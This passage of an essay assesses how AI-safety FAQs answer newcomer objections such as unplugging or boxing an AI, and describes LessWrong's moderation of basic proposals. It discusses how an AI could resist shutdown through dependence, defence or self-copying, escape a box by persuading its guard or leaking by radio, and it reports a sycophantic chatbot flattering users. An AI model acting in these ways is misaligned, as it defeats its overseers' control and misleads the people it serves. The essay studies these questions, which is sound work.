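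All four replies also picture a single machine with a single switch. The author of *Can’t we just unplug it?*, a LessWrong post, had to answer the question for officials at Britain's foreign ministry and decided to say little about what an AI might want. The author gave them six properties that make any system hard to shut down:

- Rapidity: it becomes powerful before anybody can react, as with a flash flood.
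- Imperceptibility: nobody notices the danger in time, as with a secretly planned coup.
- Robustness: it has no single point of failure, as with the internet.
- Dependence: shutting it down would hurt people who rely on it, as with a large bank.
- Defence: it can fight back or deter an attack, as armies do.
- Expansionism: it spreads or copies itself, as with a computer virus.

Several of these don't require the system to have a goal or survival drive. Engineers already design online services to keep running when somebody cuts the power to some of the machines, and businesses come to depend on those services. This answer works better for an official who may have to order a shutdown, and Miles's tea robot for somebody wondering why a machine would mind.

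The author expected dependence to cause trouble first, partly because people would become attached to AI systems they treated as friends or partners. Anyone who wanted to turn such a system off might then have to persuade its users before dealing with the system itself.

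## Can a reader trace the answers back to their sources?

AISafety.info's answer about the off switch has footnotes, and its editors list *The Off-Switch Game* as further reading, so a reader who doubts the answer can look further. Answers to other recurring objections are often harder to check. The comparison below covers three objections in three resources and is based on a single, informal reading of ten short texts.

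- For "why not keep it in a sealed computer?", the texts are question 3.2 of Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, Arbital's *Boxed AI* and AISafety.info's *Why can't we just "put the AI in a box"*.
- For "why not give it rules?", they are question 5.3 of the FAQ, the "Nearest unblocked strategy" page on Arbital, and AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics?*
- For "it will be smart enough to know what we meant", they are question 4.1 of the FAQ, Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, and two AISafety.info entries. One is AISafety.info's *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* and the other is AISafety.info's *What is "Do what I mean"?*

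The table counts a source only if the entry's text identifies it well enough to look up without clicking a link. Entries can also have links behind ordinary words, so a reader who clicks may find more sources than the table counts. The AISafety.info text comes from a copy of the site, and the live entries may differ.

| Objection | Entry | Outside sources identified | Does any claim have its own source? | Dissent |
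|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal it off | *Superintelligence FAQ*, 3.2 | None | No | None |
| | Arbital, on boxing | None, only other Arbital pages | No | None |
| | AISafety.info, on boxing | None | No | None |
| Write rules | *Superintelligence FAQ*, 5.3 | None | No | None |
| | Arbital, on patches | None, only other Arbital pages | No | Only in the comments |
| | AISafety.info, on Asimov | One short story | Yes, about the story | None |
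| Smart enough | *Superintelligence FAQ*, 4.1 | None | No | None |
| | Arbital, on intentions | None, only other Arbital pages | No | None |
| | AISafety.info, on misunderstanding | None | No | "Some researchers", unnamed |
| | AISafety.info, on "do what I mean" | One forum post and one Arbital page | Yes | None |

Eight of the ten identify no outside source, and none cites a research paper. The FAQ as a whole is a little better sourced, since Alexander says at the top that he adapted it from Bostrom's book and quotes Andrew Ng's scepticism in question 2. But a reference to a book of several hundred pages doesn't help much with checking a single sentence.

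Links can also break while the text stays the same. The FAQ ends with the web addresses of three organisations, one of which, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. AISafety.info refers readers to an Arbital page, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* gives no fixed date for redirecting Arbital's old addresses. Including page titles in the text helps, because a reader who hits a dead link can still search for the title.

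### Claims with no source

Alexander writes that "according to many computer scientists", giving a superintelligence an open-ended goal without human instincts to balance it will usually end in disaster. He names none of them in that passage. Elsewhere in the FAQ he mentions Stuart Russell and Steve Omohundro, who have both made arguments of this kind, but two people do not show that "many" agree. He cites no source that would let a reader check how common the view was among computer scientists in 2016.

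The FAQ's answer on whether it is too early to worry has the same problem. It refers to "a survey of leading AI scientists" who on average expected human-level AI as early as 2040, without giving an author, year or number of respondents. A reader could start with Muehlhauser's short 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, but the most likely source is a set of polls reported in Bostrom's book, in which 2040 was the median year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance. That figure combined four groups, of which the most-cited researchers in the field best fit the words "leading AI scientists". Only 29 of them replied, and their median was 2050. If this is the right survey, the FAQ's date is ten years earlier than the median for the people it describes.

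AISafety.info's entry on boxing ends with the claim that "Experimentally, humans have convinced other humans to let them out of the box." It gives no experimenter, date or method, so a newcomer will probably imagine a psychology laboratory. The claim goes back to a role-playing game that Yudkowsky describes on his website. He played the AI, and somebody else played a guard who had a financial incentive not to release him. He won the first two games and kept the conversations secret. He later wrote on LessWrong that he had played three more for larger stakes, winning one and losing two.

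Three wins out of five is still surprising, since the guard only had to keep saying no. But the same man played the AI every time, and nobody else can read what he said. A reader who knew this would give the sentence some weight, but less than the word "experimentally" suggests.

The same entry warns that an AI might manipulate its own hardware to send radio signals. This is the easiest claim on the page to support, though it sounds the least believable. In 2014, security researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed that malicious software on a computer with no network connection could leak data to a nearby phone by radio, using the monitor cable as an antenna. The entry doesn't link to this research, so readers can't tell from it that such an attack has been documented.

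Arbital's page on patches makes only one claim about the real world, about how businesses get around bans, and gives no law or business as an example. Lenat's wargame program, Eurisko, would be a much better example because it is an actual AI system. But it appears in a comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, so a reader who starts from the Arbital page is unlikely to find it. An older copy on Arbital does open with an outside link, to a LessWrong thread about giving the Kennedy assassination a prior probability of zero. The link looks like a note the author left for himself, and it is missing from the newer copy.

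### The same argument twice

AISafety.info's entry on misunderstanding closely follows question 4.1 of the FAQ. In both, people give the machine "a very specific command" to get rid of cancer, and the command does not mention "doing this in a way humans will like". Both then make the same comparison with evolution and contraception. The entry's text does not credit Alexander.

AISafety.info's writers improved the passage. They replaced Alexander's nuclear missiles with an AI that destroys all living things because any of them might develop cancer. In a footnote, they explain that evolution doesn't really decide anything and that some researchers dispute how relevant the comparison is. But the second page still only repeats the first, and a newcomer who reads both could reasonably think that two sets of people had reached the same conclusion independently.

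The footnote would be more useful if it said who disputes the comparison and why. Critics on LessWrong have long objected that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity could not also be stupid enough to think it was making people happy while all of them begged it to stop. The editors could also cite outside work such as *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a Quanta Magazine column that argues that getting machines to understand the intent behind instructions requires understanding intelligence itself. The column also mentions a source for the phrase "do what I mean" that neither Arbital nor AISafety.info gives. It was a command on an old Lisp computer that guessed what the programmer had meant to type, and it was right surprisingly often.

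AISafety.info's entry on "do what I mean" is the best sourced of the ten. It names and describes a post by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, then recommends Yudkowsky's Arbital page for the different levels of understanding. The sourcing ends at that page, which is reasonable because Yudkowsky is explaining his own classification. At his lowest level, somebody who tells an AI to cure a patient's cancer has to veto plans that would kill the patient. At a higher level, the AI has a general idea of human health and proposes fewer such plans. At the highest, it does what people would have asked for if they were as smart as it is. Yudkowsky warns that an AI which almost always guesses correctly may be dangerous because its users will stop checking. Readers can't learn from the page whether anybody knows how to build an AI at a given level.

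Tracing the answers to their sources also shows that the resources differ on whether a machine would do what people meant. Alexander replies that the machine will understand what people meant and not care. Arbital treats acting on what people meant as something designers might build in, to a greater or lesser degree and at some risk. AISafety.info gives Alexander's answer in one entry and Arbital's in another. A newcomer who asks whether a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand what people meant gets Alexander's answer, and that entry doesn't mention Arbital's.

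### Evidence that has been overtaken

The boxing entry is also out of date. MIRI's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has numbered notes. MIRI first goes over the older argument, adding that a superintelligence's invention would be as hard for people to verify as a machine built by aliens. It then says that this was the state of the debate fifteen years ago, and that keeping an advanced AI in a box now seems "rather quaint" because AI companies are doing all they can to connect their systems to the internet. Neither Alexander nor AISafety.info's writers mention this, although a newcomer in 2026 should hear it before anything else about boxing.

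There is also newer evidence than the role-play. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes a study which found that frontier AI was more persuasive in conversation than the best-prepared and most expert humans the researchers could recruit. Training the humans did not seem to close the gap. The study does not prove that a boxed AI would get out, because persuading someone in conversation is not the same as talking a guard into breaking a rule. But it tested actual AI systems and the researchers published their work, so AISafety.info's editors would do better to cite it than to rely on a game whose transcripts are secret.

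### Mistakes still in the Superintelligence FAQ

In the comments under *Superintelligence FAQ*, readers have reported at least three mistakes, all still present in a copy stored in July 2026. Two are typing errors, a missing letter in "idiot" and a repeated "get". The third is the definition of a petaflop as a trillion operations per second, when it is a quadrillion, or 10¹⁵. One reader asked whether "peta-" meant quadrillion, and another agreed and recommended writing the number as a power of ten, since "trillion" can mean either 10¹² or 10¹⁸.

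The mistake in Alexander's definition of a petaflop does not affect his argument, which depends only on the ratio between two machines' speeds. He puts AlphaGo at 0.5 petaflops and the TaihuLight supercomputer at almost 100, so TaihuLight is about 200 times as fast however a petaflop is defined. But a reader who used his definition to compare AlphaGo with a newer computer would be off by a factor of a thousand.

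The comments do not mention several other errors. The FAQ says in one answer that AlphaGo beat the human Go champion in April 2016, and in another that it happened in March, which is correct. It refers to "the few hundred thousand years since australopithecines", though those early relatives of humans died out around two million years ago. Its sum about overpopulation on Mars is wrong too. Alexander starts with 100 colonists, doubles them every 20 years, and says that they reach 75% of a 10 billion limit after 458 years and the limit itself after 464. On his own assumptions, the answers are

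20 × log₂(7.5 billion / 100) ≈ 523 years

20 × log₂(10 billion / 100) ≈ 532 years

The colonists would have about eight years of warning instead of six, but his point that exponential growth leaves little time at the end still holds.

An error about the world economy is more serious, because Alexander uses it as evidence that a trend can be right even when it looks absurd. He says that someone in 1800 who extended the trend in economic growth would have correctly predicted an economy that doubled about every ten years by the early 21st century. That would require growth of about 7% a year. After inflation, the world economy has recently grown by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Growth is still far faster than in 1800, but the prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of two.

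References would not have prevented the mistakes about petaflops and Mars. Catching those required someone to read the comments or redo the sum, and an editor did open the text at some point to add the notes about GPT-4. But if Alexander had needed to cite a figure for current growth, he would probably have noticed that his claim about the economy did not match it.

### Why sources are scarce

When Alexander wrote in 2016, there was little to cite. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book in *Futures*, wrote that discussion of long-term AI risk had until then been mostly confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. Much of the rest was on forums and mailing lists. For example, the reply that a machine could understand people's wishes and not care about them developed partly in LessWrong posts and the arguments in their comments.

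Some early replies were on campaign pages. Around the release of the film *I, Robot* in 2004, Ontoplankton recommended in a Physics Forums post a new Singularity Institute website called "3 Laws Unsafe", which had several articles on flaws in Asimov's laws. AISafety.info's entry on the laws does not mention the site. It cites only Asimov's story "Liar!", in which a robot lies to spare people's feelings and then learns that the lies hurt them too. The story shows that Asimov saw the problem, but it is not evidence of how real robots would behave.

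In *All AGI safety questions welcome*, AISafety.info's team promised a comprehensive FAQ "with lots of links to the ecosystem". Such links are useful for a newcomer exploring the field, but they may impress a sceptic less, because the ecosystem consists mostly of people who already think the danger is real.

Some arguments need no citation because readers can judge them by thinking them through. Alexander's point about the superintelligence in a cave is one, and Arbital's argument about boxing is another. In the latter, Yudkowsky accepts that people might safely get one kind of answer out of a sealed AI, such as whether a given theorem has a proof in standard set theory. But he says nobody knows how to save the world with a list of proved theorems, which readers can test by trying to think of a way.

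The factual claims in such arguments do need sources. Reasoning alone will not settle whether a guard can resist persuasion, whether a sealed computer can transmit by radio, or whether AI companies seal their systems at all.

### Essays without references

There is some evidence that newcomers do not mind a lack of references. The experiment reported by Slate Star Codex tested four essays, including Lyle Cantor's academic-style *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI*, which several readers disliked. One thought it relied too much on authority. She argued that every field has enough important people that an outsider cannot tell whether the writer has cherry-picked them. She preferred essays that set out the logic, since she could usually spot the problems herself. Another reader found nothing wrong with Cantor's essay and thought its mainstream tone might reassure people.

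The experiment can't settle how the use of sources affects readers, because the essays differed in many other ways and the participants were followers of a blog with an informal style. Cantor pointed out that his essay was about a fifth as long as the others. It also lost more of its effect over the following month, which Alexander attributed to noise.

In an essay, a single author can put the argument in order and explain each step without interrupting a reader who already finds the subject strange. But the reader can check only the reasoning. The error about economic growth would get past almost anybody, because it appears in a confidently worded paragraph that gives no way to look up the claim.

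Alexander left out references but still relied on authority. The FAQ's first answer quotes Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Stuart Russell without saying where or when they said these things. The reader who distrusted Cantor's important people would have the same reason to distrust these, and would find it harder to look up what they said.

Numbered notes at the end seem the best compromise, since readers who only want the argument can ignore them. MIRI uses them in its answer about boxing, and Muehlhauser had already done much the same in his FAQ.

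## Do newcomers read the answers before proposing ideas?

In 2001, Yudkowsky asked people to look through his FAQ before sending him comments, and later projects have depended on newcomers doing much the same. Whether people read the answers before proposing ideas is a separate question from whether people visit the answers at all, and from whether reading them changes what people propose. A site with many visitors may still not reach the people who propose ideas, or may not change what they propose.

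### How many people visit?

When AISafety.info applied for funding in 2023, a commenter named Rachel Weinberg asked how many people visited the site, how long they stayed, what kind of people they were and how the site helped them. Steven Kaas, who led the writers, gave a figure only for the number of visitors, 15,000 in the previous 30 days. He added that this "doesn't say much about the longer term". The team had been improving the content and front page without seeking attention, and it had not yet counted visitors from that autumn's soft launch. A mention in Vox and the video for Miles's YouTube audience were still to come.

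In another exchange that year, somebody asked the team how many people visited each month and how many ended up wanting to get involved. One member answered that about 20,000 people a month came to the site's various addresses, and another described traffic as pretty low. Neither answered the second question. The two descriptions of traffic don't necessarily conflict, since someone who used two of the site's addresses may have been counted twice.

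Neither figure is good evidence of how much people read. Web analytics usually count browsers, so a person who uses a phone and a laptop counts as two visitors, and someone who leaves after five seconds counts the same as someone who reads ten answers. If each of the 15,000 visitors had opened exactly one of the site's 280 answers, the average answer would have had about 54 visitors that month.

The figures are also three years old. AISafety.info gave no newer figures in its later donation appeal, although a large readership would have helped its case.

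LessWrong, which hosts Alexander's FAQ and the old Arbital pages, is far bigger. It had about 4.2 million unique visitors and 22 million page views in 2025, or roughly five pages per visitor. Regular members open hundreds, so the typical visitor probably opened one or two. The forum's core readings total more than half a million words.

### How people in the field got there

Another way to find out whether the answers reach people is to ask those who now work on AI safety what influenced them. Open Philanthropy ran surveys like this, inviting people it thought were doing the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, including AI safety. About 200 replied in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, used the surveys in its 2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

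A grantmaker there considered the surveys good evidence that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had greatly influenced people's careers, but conceded that the surveys were bad at detecting harm, because people who answered had mostly benefited. The surveys are also bad at detecting indifference, because somebody who read an FAQ and lost interest would never have been invited to respond.

The grantmaker's conclusion is also about whole websites, so we can't tell from it how many people started by reading a prepared answer, or whether those who did had already suggested to someone that an AI be kept in a sealed box.

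### What happens to a first post

LessWrong has much better records of what newcomers propose, because a member of its team reads every new user's first post or comment before it appears. The moderators used to approve most earnest contributions and vote down the weak ones. They announced a change in 2023, in the post *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. Many new users seemed to have come to talk about AI without being particularly attached to the forum's standards of argument, and this had become much more common within a few months.

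The team explained the new procedure in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. A moderator who rejects a submission selects one or more standard reasons, and the software sends the writer a longer explanation of each. Moderators often add a message of their own. The submission then goes on a public page, usually with the reason, so that members can check the moderators' judgement. A writer who disagrees can message the team or raise it in a monthly open thread.

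Three of the standard reasons could apply to somebody who proposes a recurring objection.

| Notice | What the moderators object to | What they suggest reading or doing |
|---|---|---|
| Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content | The post lacks good reasoning, a new point, new evidence or a link to earlier discussion | A tag that collects introductory material on AI and, in some versions, the latest open thread for AI questions |
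| Not addressing relevant prior discussion | The post ignores discussion that much of the audience knows, or attacks a position without saying who holds it | The monthly open threads, the search box and the site's list of concepts |
| Confusion / muddled reasoning | The premises are strange, the conclusions don't follow, or the writer fails to respond to basic arguments | Reading more about the topic |

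None of these standard notices leads directly to the entry that answers the writer's idea. Someone who suggests an off switch gets a collection of introductory material and has to find the relevant page in it. One moderator used the off switch as an example in a draft of a fuller explanation. A newcomer who writes that "we can just unplug it" would learn that members had spent hundreds or thousands of hours on that argument, and would get a link to read before trying again. This would be better than the standard notices if the link went to a good reply.

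The moderators expect newcomers to know the established answers. In advice for first posts about AI, one moderator recommended Alexander's FAQ as a primer, followed by Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and Paul Christiano's response to it. The moderator suggested the open thread or Stampy for questions.

Another moderator had considered sending basic questions to Stampy but thought its interface was not good enough, because newcomers should be able to explain their confusion at length, as people do on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. On Stampy, visitors had to go through about three steps before they could propose a question, and they were expected to keep it to one sentence.

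### A bar that moves

The same moderator published a rough scale of contributions. Level 0 is spam, level 1 is anything a human wrote, level 2 is mostly well written or at least earnest, and level 3 does not seem very wrong or confused. At level 4, the writer is not asking "101-level stuff". Level 5 seems new and interesting, level 6 comes from aspiring researchers and other serious participants, and level 7 comes from the very top researchers.

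Until 2023, the moderators approved contributions at level 2 or above. The moderator now expected to require a level between 2.5 and 4, and to go higher if more newcomers arrived, since the forum could absorb a few weak posts but not many.

A basic but earnest question would pass at 2.5 and fail at 4. It could therefore appear on the site in a quiet month and be rejected in a busy one, even if newcomers had read as much in both. Rejections might increase because newcomers know less, because there are more of them, or only because the moderators have become stricter.

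This moderator used "101" to mean questions that nobody would ask after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or the existing debates on basic topics. People who ask such questions have, almost by definition, not read the answers. But moderators can only guess what somebody has read from what they write, and they sometimes guess wrong. The moderator was also uneasy about turning all such questions away, and wanted the people who asked them to have somewhere to go.

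### Posts written by chatbots

The team does not seem to have published totals for each rejection reason, and newer rejections are weaker evidence of what newcomers know. At the end of 2025, the team reported that the amount of new content had more than tripled and that much of it broke the rules on AI-written text. Its graph of rejected posts jumped in March 2025, and the team blamed the jump on the release of a very sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

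The timing fits, but a graph can't prove the cause. If the team is right, some of these newcomers had discussed their ideas with a chatbot before posting, and it told them the ideas were good. The team also says language models send hundreds to thousands of people to the site every day, so a newcomer may consult an assistant first and find the forum through it.

LessWrong's rules on AI text have become stricter in two stages. In March 2025, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any text from a large language model (LLM). By March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* had replaced most of that policy and required everyone to put AI-written text in a labelled block. The LessWrong team also lowered the AI-detector score above which posts are automatically rejected, and began applying this check to established members as well as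 newcomers. The team admitted that it had enforced the old rule fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

Shortly before the new policy took effect, a commenter searched the public log and found that moderators had rejected about 12 posts by hand for AI writing in six months, while software had made the vast majority of such rejections. The commenter also counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026. A moderator had earlier complained of about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, or around 360 a month. The two counts come from different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large share of submissions is AI text.

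If the software rejects a post for its style, nobody needs to judge its argument, so the rejection doesn't show whether the writer knew the standard replies. The rejection notices have also changed. A more recent one is headed "Insufficient Quality for AI Content", without the words "101-Level", so rejection counts from 2023 and 2026 would measure different things.

AI writing also makes posts harder to interpret as evidence of what newcomers have read. Before chatbots, a newcomer needed hours to write a long proposal and might come across the usual objections along the way. Now a chatbot can write the proposal in a minute and include a paragraph on instrumental convergence that its user has never read.

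### People the moderators never see

Even a perfect count of basic proposals would miss newcomers who read an answer and dropped their idea. Suppose that 1,000 newcomers think of the off switch in a year, none of them reads an entry about it, and one in ten posts the idea. The moderators receive 100 posts. If instead 2,000 newcomers think of it, half of them read an entry and drop the idea, and one in ten of the others posts it, the moderators still receive 100 posts, although they would have received 200 without the entry.

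Very few LessWrong visitors write anything. In its 2024 fundraising post, Lightcone estimated that the site's growth since 2017 had brought about 20 million additional visitors, 30,000 additional posts and 100,000 additional comments, or roughly one post or comment for every 150 visitors. The share of visitors who ever write is much smaller than 1 in 150, because regulars write many posts and comments each.

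In the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, an established member described asking a language model what an alignment researcher might think of a draft. The member wrote that the draft was now much better and "remains unpublished". Although this was not a newcomer using an FAQ, a standing answer that worked would often lead a newcomer not to post either, and a moderator would never hear about it.

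People who post basic-looking questions may know the standard arguments. One LessWrong member complained that users who asked what superintelligence would do to the economy were confused about the forum's basics. Several others blamed an influx of newcomers who had not read the older material.

A member whose own post had helped start the discussion replied that the transition to superintelligence might take months or years, that several such systems might exist at once, and that decisions about scarce resources would still have to be made. Another user had asked specifically about a transition period, and the person who had complained admitted later that they had misread the question. The user wrote that they would probably be better off not spending time on the forum.

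Experienced members evidently can't always tell someone who hasn't read the answers from someone who disagrees with them. A commenter on the moderators' plans suggested treating three cases separately: asking about the basics, not knowing them, and knowing them but criticising them. The commenter thought the last was very valuable. A moderator strongly agreed, but the standard notices don't distinguish the cases clearly.

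A commenter on the 2025 policy thought that people who paste in AI text would not bother to disguise it, because "of course they haven't read the FAQ before posting". The commenter was assuming this, and was referring to the forum's rules rather than its answers on alignment. LessWrong sends every new user a guide by direct message, but that does not ensure they read it.

At least one newcomer read a good deal before writing to question the site's ban on AI text. This person took a break from the suggested core material to study the moderators' comments on rejected posts and learn what the site would not accept.

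### When a basic question is useful

Rejected posts could still help the people who write the answers. One reader of *[New] Rejected Content Section* found a number of basic questions among them, along with a good deal of fiction. The reader thought an occasional basic question was a chance to think about the foundations again, and "maybe a reminder to write/update a FAQ", but that too many would go unanswered or be answered only by other enthusiastic newcomers.

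This is a sensible way to treat repeated questions. If people keep proposing something that already has an entry, the entry may be hard to find, out of date or unconvincing, and blaming the newcomers won't reveal which. The page of rejections is public, so AISafety.info's editors could count how often each objection comes up in posts that people wrote themselves. This would help them decide which entries to improve first better than the open threads they started for all questions, because people who are too sure of their idea to ask about it are less likely to post there.

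The moderator who wanted a home for basic questions also suggested an "argument wiki" that would collect arguments for and against each claim, for readers at every level. Arbital had attempted something like this.

### Does reading change what people propose?

Alexander's 2016 experiment showed that reading an essay can raise concern about AI risk a little, but he did not ask readers how they would make AI safe. Field measured agreement with common objections and found that a short passage barely changed it. But everyone in that survey had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year, and some were safety researchers. People who had just heard of the problem might be easier to persuade, or might not follow the passage.

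Members of LessWrong have also suggested asking new users a few questions before they post, or making them tick a box to say they have read the guidelines. One member was trying to build a program to generate tests on the forum's core readings. Another thought such tests would measure how well people guess the approved answer more than how well they understand the material. A quiz on instrumental convergence would have the same problem, since a newcomer could learn the approved reply to the off-switch question and still propose an off switch elsewhere.

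### An experiment on first posts

LessWrong could get a much better answer with an experiment, because it already holds every first submission before publishing it. It might work like this:

1. When a new user submits a post or comment that proposes a fix for AI, a language model picks the entry that best matches it, and a moderator checks the choice.
2. The software assigns the writer at random to one of two groups. One group sees the matching entry, and the other sees a general welcome page of about the same length. Both therefore face the same delay.
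3. Everybody can then submit the text unchanged, revise it or withdraw it.
4. Raters who don't know which group a writer was in judge whether each submission makes the proposal without dealing with the usual reply.
5. The researchers compare everybody who was offered the entry with everybody who was offered the welcome page, including those who never read either.

The last step matters because people who read what they are offered are probably more careful than people who don't. If the researchers looked only at those who had read the entry, they would mistake some effects of that carefulness for effects of the entry.

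A useful experiment would need a fair number of newcomers. Suppose that a share p₁ of the welcome-page group ignores the usual reply, and a smaller share p₂ of the other group does. By the ordinary statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference), each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If the entry cuts the share from 40% to 30%, that is about 353 per group, or 706 in all. With three suitable submissions a day, LessWrong would need about eight months. If the entry only cuts the share to 35%, the experiment needs about 1,466 people per group and would take more than two and a half years. An entry with a small effect would therefore be hard to distinguish from one with none.

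Withdrawals would be the hardest result to interpret. Somebody who withdraws a proposal may have changed their mind, or may have felt unwelcome and given up, as the person with the question about the economy nearly did. The researchers could ask those who withdraw for a one-line reason and check whether they post anything in the next three months. If the entry reduced basic proposals mainly by driving people away, the drop would look like a success to moderators even though the field had lost newcomers it wants.

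AI-written posts would need separate treatment. A writer could paste the entry into a chatbot and ask it to revise the proposal, and the raters would see a post that deals with the usual reply even if the writer hadn't read it. Asking writers to explain in a sentence or two why the reply doesn't defeat their idea would help, though some would have the chatbot answer that too.

The experiment would also cover only people who want to post on LessWrong, who are unusual even among newcomers. AISafety.info could test a broader group more cheaply. In its 2023 funding application, it planned to use A/B testing, which shows visitors different versions of a page at random, to find out how to make its information easier to take in and share. The team could use the same method to ask visitors how they would keep a dangerous AI under control, asking half of them before they read an entry and the other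 half afterwards. Some people would leave before reaching the later question, so the team would have to count them too. The team could then compare what newcomers propose with and without the answer. So far it has published only a number of visitors.
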